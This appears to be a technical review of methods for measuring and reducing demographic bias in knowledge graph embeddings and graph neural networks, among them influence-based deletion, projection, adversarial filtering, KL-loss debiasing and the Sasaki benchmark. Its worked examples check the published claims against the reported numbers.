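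In a one-dimensional example, 18 male engineers are fixed at 1 and 2 female engineers at −1. Minimizing the average squared distance from the engineer point x to all 20 puts x at their mean, 0.8. The average error is then (0.8 + 1)² = 3.24 for women and (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 for men, so the group bias, which is the difference, is 3.2. For any x, the bias is (x + 1)² − (x − 1)² = 4x, so its gradient is 4.

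To estimate the effect of removing one man:

1. His squared distance is (x − 1)², so his gradient at x = 0.8 is 2 × (0.8 − 1) = −0.4.
2. The curvature of a squared distance is 2, which gives −0.4 / 2 = −0.2.
3. Dividing by the 20 triples gives a shift in x of −0.01.
4. Multiplying by the bias gradient gives a change in bias of −0.04.

The estimate is close to the exact answer of −0.042. The same steps give +0.36 for one of the women. Removing a woman's triple would therefore increase the bias nine times as much as removing a man's would reduce it.

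On the real graph, Du and colleagues simplified the curvature so that the computation per triple no longer grows with the size of the graph. With this change, only triples within two links of an occupation can affect its score. The most influential triples were mostly those recording people's occupations. Triples about people with many recorded facts had almost no influence. As in the example, removing women's triples mostly pushed the score towards men, and removing men's pushed it towards women.

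They then deleted between 500 and 5,000 of the most influential triples for an occupation and retrained the model. The correlation between the estimated and actual changes was above 0.95 for every occupation tested. In their charts for mathematician, singer and artist, the bias score fell steeply after these deletions but barely changed when the same number of triples were deleted at random.

The experiment shows that the estimates work, but random deletion is too easy a comparison because most triples in a graph with millions of entities have nothing to do with mathematicians. Deleting the occupations of randomly chosen male mathematicians would show whether the influence calculation does better than simple balancing.

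Making the model worse for men can also lower the score. In the example, deleting 16 of the 18 men moves x to 0 and removes the bias completely. The women's error falls from 3.24 to 1, but the men's rises from 0.04 to 1. To judge whether the deletion is worthwhile, one needs the separate errors for men and women, along with the model's accuracy on other questions.

Du and colleagues' bias score had a correlation of 0.67 with the gender mix of US occupations, so a graph that matched the US workforce exactly would probably still score as biased. Pushing the scores to zero removes associations that reflect real differences. That may be right for a hiring tool, but it would be a mistake for a model that estimates how many engineers are women.

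### Can one build a fairer graph?

Some methods replace the graph instead of editing individual facts. FairLink, for example, learns a new graph of the same size, on which anyone can then train an ordinary link predictor. It aims to make each training step on the new graph change the predictor in almost the same way as a step on the original would. It also aims for links between people in the same group to have the same average predicted probability as links between people in different groups.

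FairLink performed well on four graphs: paper citations, co-authorships, and friendships on Google+ and Facebook. On Google+, the gap between same-gender and mixed pairs fell from 6.4 to 1.4 percentage points, and AUC fell only from 94.9% to 94.4%. On the citation graph, where the sensitive attribute was a paper's topic, the gap fell from 20.9 to 5.4 points. But it isn't really unfair for papers on the same topic to cite each other more often.

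None of the four is a knowledge graph, and the second goal doesn't apply to many facts about people. In (Eva, occupation, engineer), the tail, "engineer", has no gender, so the pair is neither same-gender nor mixed. The new graph is also no longer a record of facts, so it can't be used to look anything up.

Even for friendships, averaging over pairs can hide gaps between subgroups, as *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (Mattos, Lina and Silva, 2025) shows. Suppose a model gives links between two men a probability of 80%, links between two women 20% and mixed links 50%. If there are as many pairs of men as pairs of women, the same-gender average is also 50%, so comparing the two averages shows no bias.

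### Can a few new links make a network fairer?

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community*, kept every existing link and added a small number of new ones. Their method, FairGuide, doesn't need to know what the graph will later predict. It works like this:

1. Sort people into communities, based first on their features and then on their neighbours' communities.
2. Measure how unevenly the sensitive groups are spread across the communities.
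3. For each missing link, calculate how adding it would change that unevenness.
4. Add 100 links with high scores, giving extra weight to links between groups and leaving some of the choice to chance.
5. Repeat until the limit is reached, which was between 1.5% and 4% of the original number of links.

They tested FairGuide on developers who follow each other on GitHub and on two samples of friendships from Pokec, a Slovak social network. On GitHub, a graph neural network predicted whether a developer was popular, and the sensitive attribute was whether their country was developed or developing. On Pokec, it predicted people's field of work, and the sensitive attribute was their region. The table shows the percentage-point gap between the two groups' rates of positive predictions (ΔSP).

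| Links added | GitHub | Pokec-n | Pokec-z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Random | 11.0 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| Chosen by a link predictor | 11.9 | 7.9 | 9.5 |
| Chosen by FairGuide | 8.6 | 1.3 | 3.1 |

FairGuide also reduced the gap in true positive rates on all three graphs, for example from 11.9 to 3.1 points on Pokec-n. Accuracy, measured by the F1 score, fell by less than one point. Ordinary link prediction, which fills a graph with a model's own guesses, did little to reduce the gap.

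The experiments assume that people accept every suggested link. On GitHub, accepting them would also change the label the model is meant to predict, since Lu and colleagues define a popular developer as one with more than 35 followers.

People in a social network can make a suggested link real by becoming friends, but a link in a knowledge graph states a fact, and adding (Ada, spouse, Finn) to make the family more balanced would make the graph state something false. The results therefore don't show that adding links would make a knowledge graph fairer. On large graphs drawn from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, Sasaki found that changing the data before training often improved fairness measures, but those tests concerned node classification, not the prediction of missing facts.

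A method like FairGuide could still help with a knowledge graph if it chose only among facts that might be true. It could estimate which missing facts would reduce the bias most if confirmed, and editors could look those up first and add only the ones they confirm. Eva's job would be a good candidate. This would keep the graph accurate, but as the family example shows, a fair test would have to check that predictions improve for people whose facts are still missing.

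## Can embeddings be trained to ignore a sensitive attribute?

Deleting the gender triples leaves other facts that reveal gender, so several researchers have instead changed the embeddings, aiming for each person's vector to predict occupations without revealing gender. Bose and Hamilton (2019), in *Compositional Fairness Constraints for Graph Embeddings*, imagine a button labelled "Please ignore my gender when recommending movies". Someone who presses it would expect the same recommendations whatever their gender.

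Checking that every possible recommendation is independent of the user's gender would take too long. But if scores depend on the user only through the user's vector, making that vector statistically independent of gender makes the scores independent too. This gives demographic parity, but not necessarily equal opportunity.

### Subtracting a gender direction

The simplest method changes finished vectors. Bourli and Pitoura proposed it in 2020, and Bourli tested it further:

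1. Subtract the male vector from the female vector and scale the result to length one. Call it d.
2. For each occupation vector o, calculate o · d, which measures how far the occupation leans towards female.
3. Replace o with o − λ(o · d)d. Setting λ to 1 removes the whole lean, and 0.5 removes half.

People's vectors stay the same. In the family example, full subtraction moves engineer from (1, 0.5) to (0, 0.5) and nurse from (−1, −0.5) to (0, −0.5). Finn and Eva then both score 0.25 for engineer and −0.25 for nurse. Subtracting only half as much gives Eva an engineer score of −0.25, so the model still ranks nurse first for her.

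Full subtraction reduced accuracy modestly. For the 40 most gender-biased occupations in a Wikidata extract, Hits@10 fell from 0.76 to 0.71 with TransE and from 0.79 to 0.77 with TransH. Bourli also listed the ten most likely people for each occupation. After partial subtraction, the dominant group reached its expected share in fewer of these lists.

The method can still favor one gender when the original, distance-based TransE ranks people for a job. Suppose that in the gender direction, women's vectors have 1, men's have −1, the *occupation* relation has 0.5, and each debiased occupation has 0. This direction then adds (1 + 0.5)² = 2.25 to every woman's squared distance and (−1 + 0.5)² = 0.25 to every man's. Other things being equal, men would rank higher for every occupation, including nurse.

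Gender information can also remain in other directions. If a third number in the vectors is 1 for women and 0 for men, and nurse also has a 1 there, every woman's nurse score is still one point higher than a similar man's after the subtraction.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found that word embeddings still contained gender information after debiasing. They examined one method that subtracts a gender direction based on pairs such as "he" and "she", and another that trains the model to store gender in each vector's last number, which users can then drop. They selected words with a strong gender bias in the original embeddings, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition, and tested whether the debiased vectors still revealed the direction of each word's original bias.

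| Test | Subtraction, before → after | Gender in last number, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting words into two clusters | 99.9% → 92.5% | 100% → 85.6% |
| Training a classifier | 98.3% → 88.9% | 98.7% → 96.5% |

Both methods change a word's distance from "he" and "she" but hardly change its distance from most other words, so "nurse" stays close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Bourli's results suggest that occupation vectors behave similarly. When an algorithm grouped occupations by their vectors after 80% of the gender lean had been removed, many groups still had an unbalanced gender mix.

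The experiments on word embeddings show that a score of zero on the bias measure a method targets is weak evidence that the bias is gone, but they do not show how a link predictor would treat a particular woman.

### Training against a classifier

Bose and Hamilton's method does not specify a gender direction. It trains two small neural networks against each other:

1. Pass each person's vector through the first network, the *filter*, which outputs a new vector of the same length.
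2. Have the second network, the *discriminator*, guess the person's gender from the filtered vector.
3. Adjust the embeddings and the filter to reduce

   link prediction error + λ × log(probability the discriminator gives the true gender)

4. Adjust the discriminator to raise that probability, with five such updates for each update in step 3.
5. After training, freeze the vectors and test them with a new probe.

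To handle several attributes, the method uses one filter and one discriminator per attribute and averages the filters' outputs. Each training step uses a random set of attributes, so that users can later choose any combination.

Bose and Hamilton show that the information about gender falls to zero as λ approaches infinity, if the networks are powerful enough and the discriminator is always optimal. But a filter could also achieve this by giving everyone the same vector, which would make the embeddings useless. In practice, λ must therefore balance removing information about gender against keeping the information that makes the embeddings useful.

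They tested the method on MovieLens, treating users and films as a graph. Filtering for gender, age and occupation together lowered the probe's AUC for gender from 0.71 to 0.51, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The error in predicted ratings rose 17%, from 0.865 to 1.01, although the paper describes the increase as roughly 10%.

They also compared men's and women's average predicted ratings for each film, and the gap fell sharply. Most of this research doesn't test predictions directly like this. But less informative predictions can also shrink the gap, so part of the improvement may come from the loss of accuracy.

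The results were worse on a knowledge graph. The experiment used FB15K-237 only to test the method, with three common entity labels, such as award nominee, in place of sensitive attributes. The AUC for recovering these labels from the embeddings fell from 0.97–0.99 to 0.77–0.81, while the correct answer's average rank worsened from 285 to 542. The labels are probably very useful for predicting other facts, so removing gender might reduce accuracy less.

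### Filtering finished embeddings

Arduini, Noci and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Learning for Debiasing Knowledge Graph Embeddings*, kept the filter and discriminator but left the original embeddings alone. Their method, FAN (filtering adversarial network), trains the filter to reduce

λ × (squared distance between the filtered and original vectors) + log(probability the discriminator gives the true gender)

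The first term keeps each vector close to the original, which preserves other information. FAN therefore needs no triples and works with vectors from any embedding model. It does need people's recorded genders to train the discriminator, although Kraft and Usbeck write that it does not rely on pre-specified attributes.

Arduini and colleagues tested FAN on about 200,000 DBpedia triples about people from the US. They had to clean the data by hand, partly because DBpedia classified some non-human entities, including a submarine, as people. The table shows how accurately new classifiers predicted gender and occupation, with ranges covering two lengths of training. TransD, like TransH, adjusts entity vectors for each relation.

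| | TransH, gender | TransH, occupation | TransD, gender | TransD, occupation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 67% | 49% | 68% | 49% |
| FAN, λ = 0.5 | 50–52% | 48–49% | 50–51% | 43–44% |
| FAN, λ = 0.05 | 44–54% | 48–49% | 51% | 41–43% |

Gender accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. The paper concludes that occupation accuracy did not suffer, but that is true only of TransH. With TransD, occupation accuracy fell by five to eight percentage points.

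Gender was also much harder to predict from the unfiltered embeddings than from those of Fisher and colleagues, whose classifier was 99% accurate on Freebase, so FAN had less to remove. Arduini and colleagues, who call the study work in progress, did not compare the occupations predicted for men and women, and stable accuracy doesn't show that those predictions became fairer.

### Making the gender scores equal

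Fisher and colleagues replaced the discriminator with the embedding model's own scores. If the model scores (Finn, gender, male) and (Finn, gender, female) equally, it can't tell Finn's gender. Their method adds these steps to ordinary training:

1. Score each person in the current batch of triples with every common value of the attribute. For gender there are two, and for religion, ethnicity and nationality they used the 30 most common.
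2. Turn the scores into probabilities.
3. Calculate the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far these probabilities are from a target. The usual target is equal probabilities, but a developer can choose another.
4. Adjust the person's vector to reduce the divergence, with the vectors for the relation and the attribute values frozen.

The model still trains on the gender triples, which keeps the vectors for male, female and *gender* good at detecting gender. Without the freeze in step 4, training could make the scores equal by bringing the vectors for male and female together. The model would then no longer detect gender, but people's vectors could still contain information about it.

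The total loss is

ordinary loss + w × KL loss

where w sets how much weight debiasing gets. For two genders, if p is the probability of male, the KL loss is −½ ln(4p(1 − p)). It is zero when p is ½ and grows as p moves towards 0 or 1.

In this example, Finn and male are both at (1, 0), female is at (−1, 0) and the relation *gender* is at (0, 0). The scores for male and female are 1 and −1, so p is 0.88 and the loss is 0.43. With a learning rate of 1, the debiasing step subtracts w(p − ½)(male − female) from Finn's vector. For w = 1, it subtracts 0.38 × (2, 0) = (0.76, 0), which moves Finn to (0.24, 0) and cuts the loss to 0.03.

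Finn's gender triple pushes the other way by adding (1 − p)(male − female). The two pushes balance when 1 − p = w(p − ½). Eva's position is then the mirror image of Finn's. The table shows Finn's position at this balance and both people's engineer scores if engineer stays at (1, 0.5).

| Weight w | Probability of male for Finn | Finn's vector | Finn's engineer score | Eva's engineer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
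| 1 | 0.75 | (0.55, 0) | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| 10 | 0.55 | (0.09, 0) | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.505 | (0.01, 0) | 0.26 | 0.24 |

At a weight of 10, Eva's top prediction changes from nurse to engineer. At 100, the two engineer scores are almost equal. But the first number is still slightly positive for Finn and slightly negative for Eva, so a probe could separate men from women perfectly. Further training could also magnify that difference by giving the occupations larger vectors.

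### Restoring information for approved predictions

Nationality is a reasonable clue to the languages someone speaks, so Fisher and colleagues let the model use it for that purpose. They train an *attribute vector* for each value of a sensitive attribute, such as French nationality. When the model predicts a French person's languages, it adds this vector to the person's own:

score = (person + French nationality + speaks language) · language

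For an unapproved prediction, such as whether the person is a banker, the model leaves the attribute vector out.

To train the attribute vectors, the program copies each sensitive triple under a duplicate relation, such as a second version of *nationality*, and adds the attribute vector when scoring the copy. Training thus moves the nationality information from the person's vector into the attribute vector. Developers then discard the duplicate relation.

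The attribute vectors raised the median mean reciprocal rank for approved relations by about 25% on FB15K, 6% on FB3M and 12% on Wikidata. They do not help if a person's nationality is missing from the graph, because there is no way to know which vector to add. The debiased model also cannot predict the missing nationality. People with few recorded facts may therefore benefit least.

### How much weight does debiasing need?

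On FB15K, a weight of 1 was enough to stop a small neural network from recovering gender. Religion, ethnicity and nationality needed a weight of 50 or more, and Fisher and colleagues chose 100. Part of the reason may be that making scores equal for two genders places one condition on a person's vector, while making them equal for 30 religions places 29.

The same weights did not work on the larger FB3M, where the network still predicted gender with 97.9% accuracy. Raising them to 100 for gender and 500 for the other attributes reduced that accuracy to 78.8%. The team did not adjust the weights for Wikidata because of the computation required.

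The table shows the network's accuracy for all four attributes and, in brackets, the accuracy of always guessing the most common value. The first row shows the results of Fisher and colleagues' test of Bose and Hamilton's filters, and the other debiased rows use the KL loss with attribute vectors.

| Graph and method | Gender | Religion | Ethnicity | Nationality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FB15K, four filters | 93.4% (76.7%) | 42.3% (29.2%) | 47.2% (14.2%) | 73.6% (59.4%) |
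| FB15K, KL loss | 76.7% (76.7%) | 29.1% (29.2%) | 16.6% (14.2%) | 59.4% (59.4%) |
| FB3M, KL loss | 78.8% (77.8%) | 30.6% (25.6%) | 43.1% (22.7%) | 43.5% (38.0%) |
| Wikidata, no debiasing | 99.8% (77.7%) | 84.3% (38.1%) | 80.5% (26.9%) | 74.9% (23.9%) |
| Wikidata, KL loss | 97.9% (77.7%) | 69.4% (38.1%) | 73.8% (26.9%) | 64.4% (23.9%) |

The method removed nearly all the detectable information from FB15K but much less from Wikidata. Kraft and Usbeck suggest that the removal was incomplete because the embeddings contain related information. For gender on Wikidata, a weight that was too low is a more likely explanation, since accuracy on FB3M was also 97.9% until the weights were increased.

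Fisher and colleagues think the four filters leaked because each removes only one attribute. Suppose the gender filter sets a person's gender number to 0, while the other three leave it at 1 for men and −1 for women. The average of the four outputs is then 0.75 for men and −0.75 for women, which still reveals gender.

This can't be the whole explanation. In Bose and Hamilton's published method, the discriminators take the averaged vector as input, so training should push all the active filters to remove gender. Even the gender filter alone left gender 93.3% recoverable in Fisher and colleagues' test. They set a parameter called gamma to a low value of 10 to protect accuracy. If gamma is the weight on the discriminator, for which Bose and Hamilton normally used 1,000, the test put the filters at a disadvantage. A higher weight might have removed more of the gender information, though accuracy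 had already fallen a long way.

### What does it cost?

The next table gives mean reciprocal rank on each graph, and the time for one pass through the FB15K training data.

| Method | FB15K | FB3M | Wikidata | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.680 | 0.684 | 0.493 | 68 |
| Bose and Hamilton's filters | 0.426 | not tested | not tested | 533 |
| KL loss | 0.671 | 0.682 | 0.485 | 71 |
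| KL loss with attribute vectors | 0.679 | 0.684 | 0.495 | 89 |

The KL loss reduced accuracy far less than the filters did and took far less time. Ten passes through Wikidata took about ten hours on a machine with 64 processors. These times don't include the search for a good weight, which requires training a new model for each value tried.

The averages probably understate the drop in accuracy on facts about people, because they also cover films, places and everything else in the graph. The 25% median gain from attribute vectors on FB15K suggests that the KL loss had badly damaged some predictions. Fisher and colleagues don't report accuracy on occupations separately, so the effect on the most studied prediction is unknown.

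### Does hiding gender make job predictions independent of it?

Fisher and colleagues argue that if nobody can predict a person's gender from their vector, predictions about their profession will also be independent of gender. This follows if the vector is independent of gender and the model uses nothing else about the person. The experiments show only that one type of classifier failed to recover gender, which is weaker evidence than a demonstration of independence.

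In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied vectors from which a linear classifier cannot recover gender. They proved that, under certain assumptions, a yes-or-no prediction by another linear classifier cannot reveal gender either, although a choice among several classes can.

In a version of their example with equal numbers of men and women, half the men are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the women are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). A standard linear probe can do no better than to give everyone a 50% probability of being a man, because men and women have the same average position.

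The occupations are engineer at (1, 1), pilot at (−1, −1), nurse at (1, −1) and teacher at (−1, 1), and the *occupation* relation is at (0, 0). The inner-product model ranks the occupation at the person's own position first, so it predicts that every man is an engineer or a pilot and every woman is a nurse or a teacher. The predicted job therefore reveals gender with certainty, although the linear probe could not detect it.

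Link prediction can involve choosing among many occupations, so this problem could arise in a knowledge graph. A neural network would probably detect such a simple pattern, so Fisher and colleagues' FB15K result is better evidence than a linear test would provide. *LEACE* (2023), a later method related to subtraction, defines its protection in terms of linear predictors, so it would not rule out the pattern.

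Fisher and colleagues' network was still small, with one hidden layer of 300 units. They used the same network to choose the weights for FB15K and to report the results, so success on that dataset was partly guaranteed. They advise testing with a classifier at least as powerful as any model that will use the embeddings.

A successful probe doesn't prove that predictions are still biased, either. In the family example with a weight of 100, a probe could recover gender perfectly, but the gap between Finn's and Eva's engineer scores had shrunk from 2 to 0.02. On Wikidata, the average gap between the scores for a person's true gender and the other gender fell from 2.06 to 0.49, while the probe's accuracy hardly changed. Job predictions may have become much less gendered, but Fisher and colleagues did not compare men's and women's predictions on any of the three graphs.

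Kraft and Usbeck recommend testing for bias in the task's predictions, because these can be biased regardless of what a measure of the embeddings shows. For job prediction, that means checking equal opportunity and demographic parity before and after debiasing.

### What can correlated facts and neighbours reveal?

If a person's vector were fully independent of gender, no one could predict from it alone that she plays for a women's football team. The better a method hides gender, the more it must also hide such facts, unless a developer approves an attribute vector for them.

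Removing one attribute may also leave bias linked to others. On Wikidata5M, Keidar and colleagues found demographic parity distances of 0.52 to 0.55 for citizenship, 0.47 to 0.52 for place of birth, and 0.46 to 0.57 for languages spoken. Birthplace and language could still carry much of the same information into predictions about work if a method only partly hides citizenship.

Gender information can also come from neighbouring entities. The KL loss changes people's vectors but leaves the graph's links unchanged, and it does not debias the vectors of teams, schools or the entity *female*. If a developer feeds these vectors into a graph neural network, one round of combining neighbours can put gender back into Eva's vector, because *female* is her neighbour. Deleting the gender links first would still leave links to any women's teams or girls' schools.

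Bose and Hamilton's guarantee does not cover this case, because it assumes the score depends on a person only through the filtered vector. Their probes, like those of Arduini and colleagues and of Fisher and colleagues, used only that vector. A stronger test would also give the probe the neighbours' vectors.

### Have newer studies repeated these experiments?

No one appears to have replicated the projection, FAN or KL-loss experiments on knowledge graphs in 2025 or 2026. Das and Soni measured bias in newer embedding models but did not try to remove it. Sasaki tested debiasing on large knowledge graphs, but used graph neural networks that classify people.

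The closest successor, *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs* (2025), uses social networks and includes Bose and Hamilton's filters among its methods. It also describes a penalty on the inner product between each person's vector and vectors that represent the sensitive information. The penalty resembles the subtraction method but applies during training.

The evidence for debiased knowledge graph embeddings still comes mainly from small studies published between 2019 and 2021, which used models such as TransE that were already several years old. Das and Soni's test could fill the main gap in this evidence. Researchers could train embeddings on Wikidata with the KL loss at several weights, hide some of the occupations, and check whether the difference between women and men in how accurately the hidden occupations are predicted shrinks as the weight rises.

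## Do fairness-aware graph neural networks work on knowledge graphs?

The largest debiasing tests on knowledge graphs use graph neural networks that classify people, and their results are mixed. In October 2025, Sasaki tested several debiasing methods for these networks on graphs of people from YAGO, DBpedia and Wikidata, and none reliably narrowed the gaps between groups without losing accuracy. Some of the smallest gaps probably come from useless models that gave almost everyone the same label, regardless of group.

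### How can combining neighbours widen a gap?

Suppose a graph records a hobby that 60% of men and 40% of women have, but doesn't record gender. If we guess gender from whether a person has the hobby, we are right 60% of the time. Suppose also that each neighbour has an 80% chance of being the same gender as the person. A man's neighbour then has the hobby with probability 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56, and a woman's with probability 0.44.

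A single neighbour is therefore a weaker clue than the person's own hobby, but an average over many neighbours is a stronger one. Guessing from the average is right 56% of the time with two neighbours, about 69% with 16 and about 89% with 100. A network that predicts occupations can use this clue if gender and occupation are correlated. *Subgraph Filtering for Fair Graph Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that repeated combining can reinforce sensitive information even when the features omit the attribute. People with many links have the most influence, which Luo and colleagues note can spread their sensitive characteristics through the network.

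Using links can also improve accuracy more for one group than another. Qian, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets*, built an artificial graph with two groups and two labels. Among people with the negative label, links within the first group were twice as likely as links within the second. A neural network that ignored the links classified 82% of these people correctly in the first group and 77% in the second. A graph neural network classified 95% and 79% correctly, which widened the gap from 5 to 17 percentage points.

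### What do the fairness methods change?

*Say No to the Discrimination* (2020) introduced FairGNN for graphs in which many people's sensitive attributes are missing. One network estimates the missing values. The classifier trains against a second network, a discriminator like the one in Bose and Hamilton's method. FairGNN also penalises the covariance between the estimated attribute and the prediction. With two groups of equal size and average predictions of 0.8 and 0.2, the covariance is 0.25 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.15. It is zero when the averages are equal, so the penalty pushes predictions towards demographic parity.

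NIFTY compares each person's vector with the one they would get in an altered copy of the graph. The copy has some changed features, some missing links and a different value for the sensitive attribute, such as gender. The training penalty grows with the difference between the two vectors. Like the simple counterfactual tests described earlier, NIFTY doesn't change everything gender may have influenced.

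FairSIN is designed to neutralise sensitive information and keep the rest by adding information instead of removing it. Before combining the features of a node's neighbours, it gives extra weight to those from the other group, so that a woman's vector, for example, doesn't come mostly from women.

The other two methods change the data before training. Undersampling discards examples from the larger groups. FairDrop deletes links at random, but more often between people of the same group. Suppose 80 of 100 links join people of the same gender. If FairDrop keeps 20% of those and 80% of the mixed links, 16 of each remain. Homophily falls from 0.8 to 0.5, but the graph loses about two thirds of its links.

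### What did the Sasaki benchmark find?

Sasaki made each person a node, with features such as ethnicity, religion and academic degree, and linked people by relationships such as parent and sibling. In YAGO and DBpedia, the task was to distinguish people in politics, government, education or academia (label 1) from people in arts or entertainment (label 0), and the two groups were people with Western and non-Western nationalities. In Wikidata, the task was to distinguish politicians from everyone else, and the groups were men and women.

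The benchmark covers eight methods (including the plain network with no fairness method), four network types (GCN, GAT, SAGE and H2GCN), and three stopping rules for choosing which version of a model to keep from training. Two methods produced no results on the knowledge graphs. FairGB, which rebalances the training data, ran out of memory, and BIND, which removes the people whose data most increase bias, did not finish within 24 hours.

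The table shows GCN results under the rule that keeps the most accurate version. Each cell lists accuracy in percent, then ΔSP and ΔEO (the gaps in positive prediction rate and true positive rate) in percentage points.

| Method | YAGO | DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 69.9, 24.4, 33.3 | 54.9, 10.0, 9.5 | 67.1, 2.0, 0.8 |
| FairGNN | 66.5, 18.8, 27.5 | 56.7, 13.9, 12.9 | 66.5, 0.2, 0.2 |
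| NIFTY | 71.3, 23.1, 32.0 | 59.1, 14.7, 11.2 | 67.8, 5.4, 3.2 |
| FairSIN | 71.1, 22.1, 32.7 | 60.0, 18.0, 17.6 | 73.0, 21.1, 13.7 |
| Undersampling | 69.5, 23.6, 32.5 | 56.7, 11.9, 11.5 | 72.2, 19.5, 11.6 |
| FairDrop | 61.6, 12.5, 17.2 | 56.0, 7.1, 6.2 | 66.7, 2.0, 1.7 |

FairSIN was more accurate than the plain network on all three graphs, but it also had much larger fairness gaps on DBpedia and Wikidata. Sasaki remarks that a fairness method is meant to reduce these gaps.

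Across all the combinations tested, more accurate models tended to have larger fairness gaps. The correlation between accuracy and ΔEO was 0.84 on YAGO, 0.75 on DBpedia and 0.65 on Wikidata. The correlation between AUC and ΔSP was 0.68, 0.70 and 0.87. On the six other graphs (four samples of the Pokec social network and two converted tables), these correlations ranged from −0.52 to 0.62. Sasaki concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is clearer on knowledge graphs.

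Sasaki also counted *Pareto-optimal* results, meaning those that no other result beats on one measure without doing worse on another. FairDrop had the most on every knowledge graph, with 17 on DBpedia, 6 on YAGO and 13 on Wikidata. The plain network had 7, 1 and 9. These counts are hard to interpret because four network types and three stopping rules give only 12 combinations per method, so a count of 17 must include something else, perhaps separate runs or pairs of measures. A model that gives everyone the same label has gaps of zero, which no other model can beat, so it can be Pareto-optimal without being useful.

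### How large a gap would a perfect model have?

A gap in predictions means little without the gap in the true labels. Sasaki doesn't report the true gap, but readers can calculate it from the published group counts.

| | YAGO | DBpedia | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the graph | 127,752 | 152,035 | 1,108,347 |
| People with a known group and label | 57,200 | 3,257 | 85,725 |
| Share with label 1 | 46.5% of non-Western, 48.6% of Western | 54.6% of non-Western, 67.1% of Western | 21.3% of women, 77.0% of men |
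| ΔSP of a perfect model | 2.1 | 12.5 | 55.7 |
| ΔSP of the plain GCN | 24.4 | 10.0 | 2.0 |

The plain network looks least fair on YAGO and fairest on Wikidata when judged by ΔSP alone. This is right for YAGO, where the true rates in the graph's labels differ by about two points, too little to explain a gap of 24. The network also finds a far larger share of the politicians and academics in one group than in the other, though the absolute values don't show which group benefits.

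On Wikidata, the small gap probably shows that the network learned very little. Labelling everyone a politician would be right for 66.8% of the people with a known gender and label, and the plain network scored 67.1%. Labelling every man a politician and every woman a non-politician would be right 77.3% of the time, higher than any result in the first table. Few people would want a model to use that rule, but it shows how much accuracy these networks missed.

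On Wikidata, FairSIN's ΔSP is 21 points, ten times the plain network's, partly because FairSIN is better at telling politicians from other people. Even a perfect model would have a ΔSP of 56 points. FairSIN's ΔEO of almost 14 points is a more serious problem, because a perfect model would have a ΔEO of zero.

The trade-off on Wikidata is therefore partly arithmetic, because a model that labels everyone a politician has a ΔSP of 0, while a perfectly accurate model has a ΔSP of 56 points. On YAGO, a perfect model would have almost no gap, so this does not explain the correlation there.

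### Did FairDrop really halve the gap on YAGO?

FairDrop cut average ΔSP on YAGO from 24.4 to 12.5 points and lowered average accuracy by 8.2 points, but results varied widely across the five runs. Sasaki reports variances that were apparently calculated on fractions and then multiplied by 100. If so, the standard deviation was about 10 points for FairDrop's ΔSP and about 8 points for its accuracy.

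Suppose two of the runs had a gap of 25 points and an accuracy of 71%, while the other three had a gap of 4 points and an accuracy of 55%. The average gap would be 12.4 points and the average accuracy 61.4%, with standard deviations of 10 and 8 points, almost exactly as reported. FairDrop may therefore have left the gap unchanged in some runs and failed to learn much in others. Other combinations are possible, and only the results of each run could show what happened. Failed runs would also help explain the correlation on YAGO, since they combine low accuracy with small gaps.

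FairDrop may have failed because these graphs have so few links. On Bail and the two full Pokec graphs, Sasaki's link counts are exactly twice those of Qian and colleagues, plus one link per person, so Sasaki must have counted each link in both directions and added a link from each person to themselves. If Sasaki counted links in the knowledge graphs the same way, people have on average 1.7 links in YAGO, 1.8 in DBpedia and 3.4 in Wikidata, compared with 16 and 18 in the full Pokec graphs. Deleting two thirds of the links would leave many people in YAGO with no neighbours.

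The DBpedia results are also uncertain, in their case because the test set may be small. If it contains a fifth of the people with a known group and label, the true positive rates are based on about 170 non-Western and 230 Western people, and chance alone could easily produce a difference of several points between the groups.

### Are the F1 and AUC results swapped?

The labels on the F1 and AUC rows in Sasaki's detailed results appear to be swapped. F1 combines precision and recall, and labelling everyone in Wikidata a politician gives an F1 of 80.1. The plain network labels nearly everyone a politician, but it has 80.07 in the AUC row and 59.57 in the F1 row.

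FairDrop's result on the larger Pokec-n graph also suggests that the AUC and F1 scores were swapped. Its average in the AUC row is 63.07, and the variance is consistent with four runs at about 79 and one at zero. F1 is zero whenever a model labels nobody positive, but an AUC of zero would mean that the model ranked every positive person below every negative one.

Qian and colleagues found that GCN had a higher AUC than F1 on Bail (88.8 and 79.4) and a lower AUC than F1 on Credit (67.6 and 82.9). Sasaki's figures match this pattern only if one swaps the rows.

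The correlations are probably labeled correctly. In the detailed results for DBpedia, ΔSP tends to rise with the figures in the F1 row and fall with those in the AUC row, but the published correlations with ΔSP are positive for AUC and negative for F1. This is what one would expect if the F1 and AUC rows are swapped only in the detailed results.

### Why does the stopping rule matter so much?

Sasaki's three rules keep the version of a model with the highest accuracy, the highest F1, or the highest value of

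accuracy + F1 − 0.5 × (ΔSP + ΔEO)

Sasaki then calculated how much of the variation in the results each choice explains, using Shapley values, which divide credit among several causes. On the knowledge graphs, the stopping rule explained 47% of the variation in ΔSP and 49% in ΔEO, about as much as the fairness method. The network type explained 4% and 2%. On social networks, the stopping rule explained 15% and 30%.

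The third rule is meant to balance accuracy and fairness, but it can select a useless model. Labelling everyone in Wikidata a politician scores 66.8 + 80.1 − 0 = 146.9. FairSIN's model, the most accurate in the first table, scores 73.0 + 82.3 − 0.5 × (21.1 + 13.7) = 137.9 with the F1 row corrected. A perfect model would score 172.2, so a very good model would still outscore a useless one.

Sasaki reports this rule's results for H2GCN. With FairDrop, the gaps on Wikidata were below 0.1 points and the accuracy was 66.5%. Labelling everyone a politician would do just as well, so the small gaps don't show that the model is fair.

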